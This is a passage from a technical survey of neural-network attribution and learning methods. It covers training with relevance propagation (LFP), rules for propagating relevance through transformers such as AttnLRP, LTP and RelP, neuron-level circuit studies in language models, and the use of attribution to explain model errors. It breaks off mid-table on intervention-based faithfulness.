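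They also tried a cruder reward on a task with one input, whose sign determined the class. The output for the correct class got 1 if the network's answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The network learned, but training quickly became unstable unless they divided the learning rate by 10 every 40 steps. This reward can also move an output in the wrong direction. If the correct class has an output of 2 and another class has 3, the network is wrong, and the reward of −1 lowers the 2 towards zero when it should rise.

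In the 2025 version, training with a reward that had no corresponding loss solved a simple two-class problem at a learning rate of 0.0003, but was again unstable and highly sensitive to the settings. With a reward derived from a loss, accuracy reached 100% at several learning rates.

Weber and colleagues present this freedom to choose the objective as an advantage of LFP, but backpropagation in a ReLU network has the same freedom. Its backward pass can start with any numbers at the outputs, even if they are not the derivative of a loss. With either method, it is hard to choose numbers that lead to better answers.

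For regression, Weber and colleagues suggest the reward (y − o) · sign(o) or (y − o)³ · sign(o). Both rewards are zero when the prediction is exact. With the cubed version, a small network reached a mean squared error of 0.33 on a standard dataset of Californian house prices. This shows that LFP can learn a regression task, but not how it compares with gradient descent.

### Small weights stay small

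LFP never changes a weight of zero, because its update contains the factor |w_ij|. Other updates proportional to contributions share this weakness. If the weight from a to the output were 0 and −dL/do were still 0.5, gradient descent would raise the weight by 2, while LFP would leave it at 0.

Silent neurons such as c are a separate problem, because gradient descent doesn't change their weights either. Weber and colleagues suggest unblocking connections with momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, or with noise in the activations. Noise can turn a silent neuron on, and momentum can carry a weight past zero, but neither can move a weight that starts at exactly zero.

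LFP therefore cannot train a network whose weights all start at zero, but some other methods can. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks from zero weights with the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function, though he explains that this doesn't work with ReLUs. *Conducting Credit Assignment by Aligning Local Representations* (2018) reports successfully training a wider range of networks from zero weights.

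Scaling updates by weight size also affects which solution training finds. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, 0.9 and 0.1, each multiplied by an input of 1, and the target is 2. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at 1.4 and 0.6. LFP multiplies both by the same factor and ends at 1.8 and 0.2. Both solutions output 2, but the larger weight contributes more of that output under LFP, so deleting the smaller one changes the output less.

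An older method, the exponentiated gradient, has the same tendency. It multiplies each positive weight by exp(−η · dL/dw). For a small step, this is close to multiplying by 1 − η · dL/dw, which is the LFP update. For negative weights, it reverses the sign in the exponent. The exponentiated gradient cannot change the sign of a weight, while LFP can if the learning rate times the derivative is greater than 1. The exponentiated gradient uses no attribution, and it works well when only a few of many inputs matter.

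Weber and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. In the 2023 version, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to recognise handwritten digits and then deleted its smallest weights. The network trained with gradient descent began to lose accuracy when about 70% of the weights were deleted. The network trained with LFP-epsilon, which uses the LRP-epsilon rule in the backward pass, began to lose accuracy at almost 90%. The signs of the weights stayed constant under LFP, while gradient descent kept changing some of them throughout training.

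In the 2025 version, Weber and colleagues repeated the test on larger VGG and ResNet networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of small photographs) and images of birds, skin lesions and food. They pruned only weights in convolutional layers, did not retrain the networks, and averaged the results over three runs. They ranked the weights by size within each layer, by size across the whole network, or by relevance. LFP-trained networks kept their accuracy longer as weights were pruned in most cases, but gradient-trained networks did better in a few.

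These results fit the theorem, which suggests that the sparsity comes from the factor |w|. The experiments compared the method with ordinary gradient descent, so they cannot show that relevance adds anything. A fairer baseline would be gradient descent with each step multiplied by |w|, or with a penalty that favours small weights.

### Activations other than ReLU

The theorem requires LFP-0, activation functions that are ReLUs or similarly made of straight lines through zero, and a reward derived from a loss. Weber and colleagues note that their experiments generally don't meet these conditions, because they use LFP-epsilon, and conclude that LFP usually follows a different strategy from gradient descent. This overstates the difference for ReLU networks, because the 2023 version set ε to 0.000001, which matters only when a neuron's contributions almost cancel. For a neuron with an incoming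 sum of 1, it changes the update by one part in a million.

With other activation functions, LFP differs from backpropagation because, like LRP-0, it uses the ratio a_j / z_j where backpropagation uses the slope. A negative ratio would make LFP push weights the wrong way, so Weber and colleagues require activation functions whose output never has the opposite sign to the sum z_j.

They compared the methods on a single neuron with the SiLU function, z · σ(z), which dips to about −0.28 at z = −1.28 and rises back towards zero as z falls further. The neuron started with two weights of −1 and two inputs of 1, so z was −2. The slope there is about −0.09, while the ratio of output to input, a_j / z_j, is about 0.12. When the aim was to raise the output, gradient descent made z more negative and the output got stuck near zero, while LFP increased z, crossed the dip and reached positive outputs.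 When the aim was to lower the output, gradient descent found the bottom of the dip, while LFP could overshoot it. LFP didn't follow the slope in either task, which helped in the first and could hurt in the second.

A step function outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Its slope is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else, so ordinary backpropagation cannot send a signal through it, but LFP can. If neuron a were a step neuron with a threshold of zero, its sum of 4 would give an activation of 1, and LFP would use 1/4 in place of the slope. A positive reward would increase the neuron's incoming weights, and a negative reward would shrink them.

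But a signal that gets through may still not improve the network. Raising the neuron's sum from 4 to 5 leaves its activation, and so the output, unchanged. Lowering the sum has no effect until it passes zero, when the neuron switches off and the output jumps. There is therefore no guarantee that a small step will reduce the error. A step neuron that is off has an activation of zero and gets no reward, so LFP cannot detect when switching it on would help.

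In the 2025 version, networks with step functions did better than chance on three toy problems but considerably worse than networks with other functions, and the results depended heavily on the initial weights. Weber and colleagues report in a conference poster that adding noise to the activations gives LFP a usable signal in such networks.

Researchers usually train networks with step functions by using a surrogate gradient, which keeps the step in the forward pass but replaces its slope in the backward pass with that of a smooth function. In LFP, the ratio a_j / z_j plays the same role, although LFP is often said to need no such approximation. The ratio comes from the relevance rule, whereas users of surrogate gradients have to choose the smooth function.

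### Tests on image classifiers

Weber and colleagues first checked that LFP could learn. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, to separate points on a plane arranged in blobs, circles or a swirl. LFP solved these problems with suitable learning rates. They then timed it on handwritten digits against four alternatives, including gradient descent, feedback alignment (described below) and a search that kept 1,000 candidate networks. They conclude that LFP converges similarly to gradient descent and needs about as much computation, as one would expect because both methods use one forward and one backward pass.

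The 2023 version compared LFP-epsilon with gradient descent on CIFAR-10 over 20 passes through the data, averaging five runs. The two methods reached similar accuracies with both a fully connected network and LeNet, but at different learning rates. The theorem helps explain why the rates differed, since the size of the weights changes the effective learning rate under LFP.

In the 2025 version, Weber and colleagues trained a VGG-like network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also fine-tuned VGG-16 and ResNet-18, both pretrained on ImageNet, on the bird, skin lesion and food images. LFP worked with the ReLU, SiLU, hyperbolic tangent and ELU activation functions. Fine-tuning is a favourable test for LFP, because the large weights of a pretrained network are probably already useful.

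LFP worked less well on a vision transformer. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to recognise bean plant diseases, using relevance rules developed for transformers. Each pass through the data took only slightly longer than with gradient descent, but LFP learned much more slowly and was less accurate after 100 passes. They call for better rules for such networks. The experiment used Adam, which largely cancels scaling factors such as |w|, so this scaling is unlikely to have caused the poor result. The way rewards pass through attention and normalisation layers is a likelier cause.

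### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks are the main application for which LFP might offer something that the ordinary gradient cannot. Their neurons communicate through brief pulses, as biological neurons do, and special hardware can run them with little energy. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, each neuron has a potential U that accumulates input over time:

U[t] = β · U[t−1] + (weighted input at time t) − θ · (1 if the neuron fired at t−1, otherwise 0)

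The neuron fires when its potential U is above the threshold θ. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of U remains from one time step to the next. Firing is a step function, so training with gradients requires a surrogate for its derivative.

Weber and colleagues showed the network each handwritten digit for 5, 15 or 25 steps in a row and tried values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for β. The reward for the correct class faded once its output fired in more than half of the steps. The penalty for an incorrect class was small while its output fired in fewer than half. For example, with 25 steps, an incorrect class that fired ten times got a penalty of only about 0.08.

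In the 2023 version, LFP-epsilon with the best settings matched the surrogate gradient's accuracy, but it did worse when β was small or the sequence was short. Neurons fire less often in those cases, and silent neurons pass on no reward. With β = 0.3 and five steps, most weights hardly changed, with the last layer's biases the main exception. The 2025 version reports accuracy as good as or better than the surrogate gradient's over a range of settings.

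The later experiments also included CIFAR-10, with two convolutional spiking networks and 25 time steps. LFP took about as long as the surrogate gradient and was at least as accurate. The experiments also tested R-STDP (reward-modulated spike-timing-dependent plasticity), which changes a connection according to the timing of the pulses on either side of it and whether the result earned a reward. R-STDP trains one layer at a time. It took about 35,000 seconds to reach the last layer, and its accuracy remained close to chance. Weber and colleagues used the published settings for R-STDP almost unchanged but chose the best of three learning rates for LFP and the surrogate gradient, so the results are stronger evidence for LFP as an alternative to surrogate gradients than for the limits of R-STDP.

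### Rules that separate positive and negative contributions

LRP's developers recommended the alpha-beta rule for sharp heatmaps, and the z-plus rule has a mathematical derivation. Neither advantage helps with training. In the example network, z-plus gives b no share of the reward, so the weights into and out of b would stay the same, even though weakening b is one way to raise the output. In a deep network, z-plus would also send nearly the same pattern of reward to the early layers whichever output was rewarded, because of the collapse that Sixt and colleagues described.

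The 2023 version tested two rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately but use both. One was the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The other, z+z−, divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, so rewards can shrink from layer to layer but never explode. At the output of the example network, z+z− would give 4/7 of the reward to a and −3/7 to b.

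Weber and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 20 ImageNet classes with these rules and averaged three runs:

| Method | Starting from random weights | Starting from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| LFP-epsilon | about equal to gradient descent | about equal to gradient descent |
| z+z− | much worse | about equal, with very few sign changes |
| Alpha-beta | chance level | clearly worse |

They attribute the alpha-beta result to the rule multiplying the size of the reward by about 1.5 per layer on average, which compounds to a factor of more than 400 over 15 layers. Using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and one of the other rules in the convolutional layers worked better than z+z− alone, but still much worse than LFP-epsilon when training started from random weights.

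The signal from the z+z− rule was very stable. In a network with 500 hidden layers, similar inputs still got similar rewards at the input layer, while gradients and LFP-epsilon resembled noise. But a consistent signal does not necessarily show how each weight should change, and such deep networks were still not trainable. In a separate experiment, LFP with z+z− or alpha-beta tolerated added layers somewhat better than the other methods, but its accuracy had already dropped at six hidden layers and was at chance level at 20.

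The 2025 version therefore dropped most of the specialised rules. Weber and colleagues explain that LRP and LFP have different goals, and that changing helpful and harmful connections by different amounts can destabilise training. This is evidence that a rule's quality as an explanation doesn't predict its usefulness for training. The best rule in their tests was the one closest to the gradient. They did not test z-plus, so the evidence against it is the calculation above and the results for related rules.

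### Other ways to assign credit to hidden neurons

Weber and colleagues describe LFP as similar to Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together. In the simplest Hebbian rule, the change in a connection's weight is proportional to a_i a_j, the product of the two neurons' activations. A reward-modulated version multiplies this by the overall reward, so connections that were active before a success become stronger.

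In the example network, a global reward of 0.5 would change the weight from x2 to b by 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. This makes b more active and so lowers the output, although the reward was meant to raise it. LFP changes the same weight by −2, because b's local reward is negative. A single global reward is the same for active neurons that helped and those that hindered. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) places Hebbian rules that use labels among the current alternatives to backpropagation. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) describes a newer form in which competition between neurons makes it possible to train deeper networks.

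BrainProp, proposed by Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema in 2020, also learns from rewards but gives each neuron its own signal. The network chooses one output as its answer, and feedback connections carry a signal from that output to the neurons that influenced it. The difference between the actual and expected reward determines the size and direction of the weight changes. This is equivalent to backpropagation for one output at a time. LFP instead rewards every output of a classifier at once and usually requires the correct class label. Weber and colleagues cite BrainProp in arguing that leaving inactive connections unchanged is closer to biology.

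LFP, backpropagation and the basic form of BrainProp all need the backward signal to use the same weights as the forward pass. This is a problem for models of the brain, where connections mostly carry signals in one direction. Feedback alignment avoids it by sending the error backwards through fixed random weights. Suppose that in the example network these are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3 for a, b and c, while the true output weights are 1, −1 and 2. The weight from x2 to b then rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 when it should fall by 1. Training can still succeed because the forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful.

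Nøkland simplified this further in direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through a separate random matrix. A layer can therefore update before the layers above it do. He found that fully connected networks trained this way performed almost as well on handwritten digits and CIFAR images as networks trained with backpropagation.

The gap is much larger in some modern networks. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the matrix being fixed, while a hidden neuron's effect on the output changes with the input. They replaced the matrix with a small network at each layer, which learns to predict the correct answer from that layer's activations. They used the derivatives of this small network as the feedback. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the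 ResNet-32 rows, the two alternatives trained the network as 16 separate modules.

| Network and dataset | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | With learned feedback networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 80.7 | 87.4 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.3 | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 60.6 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 50.5 |

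Learned feedback greatly narrows the gap, but more than ten points remain on ResNet-32. LFP can match gradient descent more closely because its backward pass uses the exact weights. However, it lacks the benefits that motivate feedback alignment, since it needs symmetric weights and can't process a layer until it has processed the one above.

Other methods give each layer its own target or objective. *FFR* (2026) surveys several of them, including target propagation, which computes the activations each layer should have had, and predictive coding, which uses local prediction errors. It also mentions methods that add noise and measure how the result changes, without needing a derivative or an attribution. The Forward-Forward algorithm trains each layer to respond differently to real and false examples, with no signal from the layers above. *The Price of Locality* (2026) examines why Forward-Forward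 performs worse than backpropagation. *Conducting Credit Assignment by Aligning Local Representations* includes a version of its method for networks without derivatives, so LFP is not the only option for step functions.

The evidence for LFP still comes from the group that proposed it. Weber and colleagues tested it on controlled tasks, mostly classification with small or medium-sized networks, and left reinforcement learning and wider comparisons to future work. No independent replication or direct successor seems to have appeared by late 2026, and ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists no later paper by Weber on the method. Weber and colleagues suggest replacing LRP with another source of local rewards, preferably one that needs no backward pass. The theorem would not cover such a method, so researchers would have to show separately that rewarding a neuron's contribution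 improves the network.

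## 2024 to 2026: relevance propagation inside transformers

The transformer rules that LFP borrowed are a later addition to LRP. The original rules divide up weighted sums, but a transformer also multiplies activations together and rescales them. By 2024 there were two competing ways to pass relevance through these steps. Researchers soon used the resulting scores to look for the MLP neurons responsible for particular behaviours of language models.

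### Three steps that break conservation

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Every layer adds one update from attention and one from an MLP block to it, and the running sum of these updates is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token.

Each attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can draw on. The dot product of the query with each key gives that token's score, x_i. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, s_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j). The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

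The MLP blocks of most current language models also contain products. For each neuron, two weighted sums of the hidden state produce a gate and a value. The gate passes through the SiLU function and is then multiplied by the value to give the neuron's activation.

In simple networks, LRP-0 is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. Applying the same rule to a neuron that multiplies a gate by a value doubles the relevance. For example, if the gate is 2 and the value is 3, the activation is 6. If the neuron has a relevance of 6 to pass on, the rule assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to the gate and 3 × 2 = 6 to the value, for a total of 12.

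| Rule | Gate | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gate held fixed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Half each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Effect of setting the factor to zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |

No rule that conserves relevance can match both ablation effects. The even split does agree with the Shapley values and with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. But in the LSTM tests by Arras and colleagues, splitting relevance evenly did very badly, and giving all of it to the signal did best. That result may not carry over to a gated MLP, where the gate isn't confined to values between 0 and 1 and can carry as much information as the value.

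Normalisation causes the opposite problem by making relevance disappear. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the hidden state and divides by the standard deviation. A simpler version, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square. For a hidden state with values 1 and 7, the root mean square is 5, so the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. Doubling both inputs would leave the outputs unchanged, so the input-times-gradient scores for each output must cancel. For the output of 1.4, they are −0.028 and 0.028, which sum to 0 rather than 1.4.

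When all the scores are zero, the softmax produces equal, nonzero weights, so part of each weight does not come from any input, much like a bias.

### Fixed attention or divided attention

Ali and colleagues proposed the first answer in 2022, which is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants during the backward pass:

- attention: y_q = Σ_k const(A_qk) · v_k
- layer normalisation: y_i = (x_i − mean) / const(√(variance + ε))

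Here A_qk is the weight that token q gives to token k, and v_k is the value of token k. With the marked quantities fixed, both steps are weighted sums, and LRP-0 can divide each sum among its inputs. In the RMSNorm example, the input of 7 gets the full 1.4. *Playing the Network Backward* also fixes the attention weights and describes the result as an explanation conditioned on the network's actual attention pattern.

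The second answer is AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024. It passes relevance through the attention weights as well. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give its two main rules. For the product O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip, half of the relevance of each term goes to the weight and half to the value:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2·O_jp + ε)

The formula for R(V_ip) is the same except that it sums over j. For the softmax, a Taylor expansion gives

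R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_j R(s_j))

An attention head draws on two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and −4, the output is 3 − 1 = 2, and its relevance in this example is also 2. Treating the attention weights as fixed assigns relevance of 3 and −1 to the values and none to the scores. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between values and weights, so each pair gets 1.5 and −0.5. The softmax rule then assigns 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75) ≈ 0.82 to the first score and 0 to the second. The values and scores together receive about 1.82 of the original 2, so AttnLRP loses some relevance at the softmax.

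The softmax rule also has a hidden baseline. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the weights nor the output, but the relevances of the scores become about 8.3 and −7.5, with their sum still 0.82. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* found the same problem with shifted inputs, whereas here the shift is one step deeper in the network.

Fixed attention also gives no credit to a neuron that matters only because it makes a later head attend to the right token, since all of that neuron's influence runs through the attention weights. AttnLRP can credit such a neuron. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP, even though it relaxes conservation, because in earlier tests it was the most faithful method for scoring the input tokens of transformers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche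 and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP scores to shift a model's reliance from text towards images or sound.

However, *Playing the Network Backward* reports evidence for passing relevance only through the values. On an image transformer, the score for locating objects fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when ordinary gradients passed through the whole attention block instead. But the experiment did not use AttnLRP's softmax rule, and locating objects is a weak test of whether a method assigns credit correctly.

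### An adjustable split, and rules for any architecture

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the choice between these answers a setting. Their method, LTP, starts with the weights that convert the last hidden state into the target token's logit. It passes them backwards to find, at each layer and token, the direction in which a change in the hidden state would raise the logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output and that direction. For example, an output of (2, 1) and a direction of (3, −1) would give 6 − 1 = 5.

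At each gated neuron, LTP combines the path through the gate and the path through the value, with weights that add up to 1. At each attention head, it does the same with the paths through the query, key and value. Putting all the weight on the value path at attention heads gives fixed attention, and weighting the two paths equally at gated neurons gives the even split. LTP needs one forward and one backward pass, however many components it scores, and doesn't need a second prompt for comparison. It includes effects that pass through later layers, which the simpler direct logit attribution method leaves out.

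Jantsch and colleagues tested input-token scores on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the right answer, and then kept only those tokens, which should preserve it. The table gives the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
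| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Input times gradient was hardly better than chance on two of the three datasets. LTP performed best on all three, though the average attention weight came close on questions about a passage. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, which LTP resembles most and whose softmax approximation it borrows, so it doesn't show whether the adjustable split improves on the even one.

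Each new architecture has needed its own code for propagating relevance, which is a more practical obstacle. Lee and Millan Arias note that the software for AttnLRP supports a short list of model families and needs a modified copy of each model. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It applies them along the computation graph, the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for backpropagation.

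That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. Dividing relevance at a skip connection requires both terms of the sum, but PyTorch doesn't store them, because the derivative of a sum is 1 whatever the terms are. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues down the graph until it reaches operations that did store their values, recomputes the missing terms from those values, and completes the division.

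DynamicLRP had rules for 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including speech models and Mamba, a language model that doesn't rely on attention. On a perturbation test, it scored 1.77 on the image classifier VGG, against 1.69 for a specialised LRP library, and the two were equivalent on a vision transformer. These results are good evidence that the method runs on nearly any network, but weaker evidence that each rule is right. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute size, which Bach and colleagues had given as a counterexample because it ignores signs.

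### Attribution patching and RelP

Activation patching, which copies in a component's activation from another run, needs a separate run for every component, and a language model with 8 billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in the original run) × derivative of the output

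In the example network, the formula correctly gives an effect of 2 for patching neuron c from 0 to 1. For setting input x2 to 0, it gives (0 − 2) × (−1) = 2 instead of 3, because c switches on as x2 falls. A deep transformer has many more such nonlinearities between a component and the output.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the derivative with an LRP coefficient, the component's relevance divided by its activation. In a ReLU network without biases, the LRP-0 coefficient equals the derivative, so the two methods agree. Any difference in a transformer must come from the rules for its other steps. RelP holds attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, splits relevance evenly between the two factors of a gated product, and uses the ratio of output to input for activation functions such as SiLU.

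Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on a standard task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". They built 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and compared the estimates with real activation patching in eight models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen2 with 7 billion.

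RelP agreed better with activation patching across these models, and its advantage was largest for the outputs of MLP blocks and for the residual stream. The gap was widest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects and RelP had 0.956. GPT-2 has no gated products, so the improvement there must have come from the treatment of attention, normalisation or the activation function rather than from the even split. RelP ignores any effect a component has by changing later attention weights, so on this task removing gradient noise evidently mattered more than including those effects.

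Each score in this experiment was a sum over all the dimensions of a block's output. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum, so a method can predict the effect of a whole block well and still give inaccurate scores to the neurons inside it.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues also developed RelP independently and applied it to single MLP neurons. They found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can reproduce subject–verb agreement, a result that depends partly on their choice of attribution method.

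They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Then they tested circuits of different sizes on 40 new pairs. The measure m was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, and they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

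If the full model scores 5, the model without any of its neurons scores 1, and the circuit scores 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues call a second measure completeness. It uses the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. It should be close to zero, because a high value would mean that the circuit left out redundant neurons that can perform the task without it.

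The researchers compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. When integrated gradients chose the circuit, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. With RelP, neuron circuits were as compact as circuits of features trained on MLP outputs, and RelP used one backward pass instead of the ten used by integrated gradients. Circuits of MLP neurons were also smaller than circuits built from other parts of the model when the researchers ranked units without paired sentences, using zero as the baseline.

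Another advantage of neurons is that they are the model's own units, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly and leaves an uninterpretable error. But circuits of equal size may not be equally easy to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also count the same neuron at two positions in the text as two units.

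Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they also scored each connection between neurons by the share of the output that flows through it. About 100,000 connections were enough for a faithfulness above 80%, so even a task as simple as verb agreement involves many more connections than neurons. The scores worked better when they measured only the direct effect of one neuron on another, leaving out routes through other MLP neurons.

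The researchers next looked for intermediate steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP gave 257 neurons high scores. From these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written earlier, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

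The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group was in layer 23. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases. This is strong evidence that scoring identified a neuron with a real and specific effect. The evidence for the groups is weaker, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked one multiplier for each group.

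### Neurons for a particular language

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, asked whether some MLP neurons serve one language more than others. Earlier work had identified such neurons by how often they were active. Le and Li used relevance, in four steps:

1. Run many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese through LLaMA2-7B, and use AttnLRP to score every MLP neuron on each text.
2. For each neuron and language, calculate the kurtosis of the scores, a statistic that is high when most scores are close to average and a few are extreme.
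3. Select the neurons with a high kurtosis for the target language compared with the others.
4. Set those neurons to zero and test the model on multiple-choice questions in all three languages.

They compared the results with those from masking the same number of random neurons and from LAPE, an activation-based method. The table lists accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero | Loss in the target language | Largest loss in another language |
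|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 9.1 (Vietnamese) |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 14.9 | 10.6 (English) |
| CRANE, Chinese | 1.6 | 3.8 (Vietnamese) |
| Random, English | 3.3 | 2.9 (Chinese) |
| Random, Vietnamese | 1.2 | 2.0 (Chinese) |
| Random, Chinese | 3.1 | 2.0 (English) |
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 (Chinese) |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | none (accuracy rose) | 0.9 (Chinese) |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.6 | none |

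The neurons that LAPE picked hardly mattered, which is further evidence that activation is a poor guide to contribution. CRANE found neurons that did matter, at least for English and Vietnamese, but it is much less clear whether they belong to one language. Masking the "English" neurons lowered the English and Vietnamese scores by about 24% each, relative to their original values. The Vietnamese set was more selective: masking it lowered the Vietnamese score by 40% and the English score by 23%.

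Le and Li give each result a single score, which is higher when the loss is large in the target language and small elsewhere. They state that CRANE beats both alternatives in every setting, but for Chinese it scored 0.08 and random masking scored 0.15. One possible reason is that CRANE uses kurtosis, which measures the shape of a distribution and ignores its scale. A neuron whose relevance is always tiny can have the same kurtosis as one whose relevance is a thousand times larger, so step 3 can discard the size information from step 1.

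### Explaining real failures

Researchers chose verb agreement and state capitals as tasks because they expected a tidy mechanism. Tan and colleagues instead applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on ordinary benchmarks. They attributed the logit of the wrong token the model produced minus the logit of a better alternative, so positive relevance supports the mistake and negative relevance opposes it.

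This requires a single token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models each proposed one for every failure, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers kept a case only if substituting a better token made the answer correct and the two tokens' logits differed by more than 1. Most failures did not qualify.

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable cases | How far attribution explained the usable cases |
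|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | most, from the input scores alone |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | 300 | 17.0% | most, from the input scores alone |
| EvalPlus (writing code) | 270 | 19.6% | most, from the input scores alone |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 91 | 40.7% | many remained unexplained |

About 196 of the 926 failures were usable, so the method could have explained at most about a fifth of them. Two of the researchers also looked at the scores and judged whether each case counted as explained.

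In the most common failure pattern, a token that should have mattered received too little relevance. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B favored a comma even though the instruction forbade commas. The word "commas" received no negative relevance in that model, but clearly negative relevance in the larger Qwen3-4B. In other failures, especially in code and agent tasks, an irrelevant token received too much relevance. These readings have some causal support, because masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough on average to turn the model away from its mistake.

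When Tan and colleagues found nothing in the input scores, they traced relevance from layer to layer. One model should have begun its answer with an opening bracket but wrote "First" instead. The bracket was slightly ahead of "First" at layer 16, but several large contributions in later layers put "First" ahead.

Arithmetic errors were harder to explain. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B produced 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and no input token explains the error. Tan and colleagues had summed the relevance within each hidden state to keep long texts manageable. They suspect that explaining such errors requires scores for individual neurons, but left that analysis for future work.

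Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the instruction-following failures. Larger models usually preferred the better token, and the relevance of the prompt became more negative, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. Part of this shift is automatic, because the relevance scores roughly add up to the worse token's logit minus the better token's, and that total has to fall when a model corrects its preference, whatever the reason. It is more informative that the words of the instruction had negative relevance, counting against the mistake, in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

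## 2023 to 2026: attributions checked by intervention, and attributions learned by training

Researchers who look for circuits in language models usually judge an attribution method by intervention. They keep the components with the highest scores, replace the activations of all the others, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Some now also use this test as a training objective, optimizing the scores by gradient descent instead of deriving them from a propagation rule.

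### Keeping some neurons and replacing the rest

As in activation patching, the replacement values often come from a second prompt, called the counterfactual input, which resembles the first but usually has a different answer. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the common argument that each component then takes only values it would take on some input, which is not true when researchers add noise to it or set it to a constant.

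In the example network, the original input (1, 2) gives an output of 1, and the counterfactual input (1, 0) gives 4. Faithfulness is the share of the change from 4 to 1 that the kept neurons produce.

| Neurons kept | Activations of a, b, c | Output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 0, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| a | 4, 0, 1 | 6 | −0.67 |
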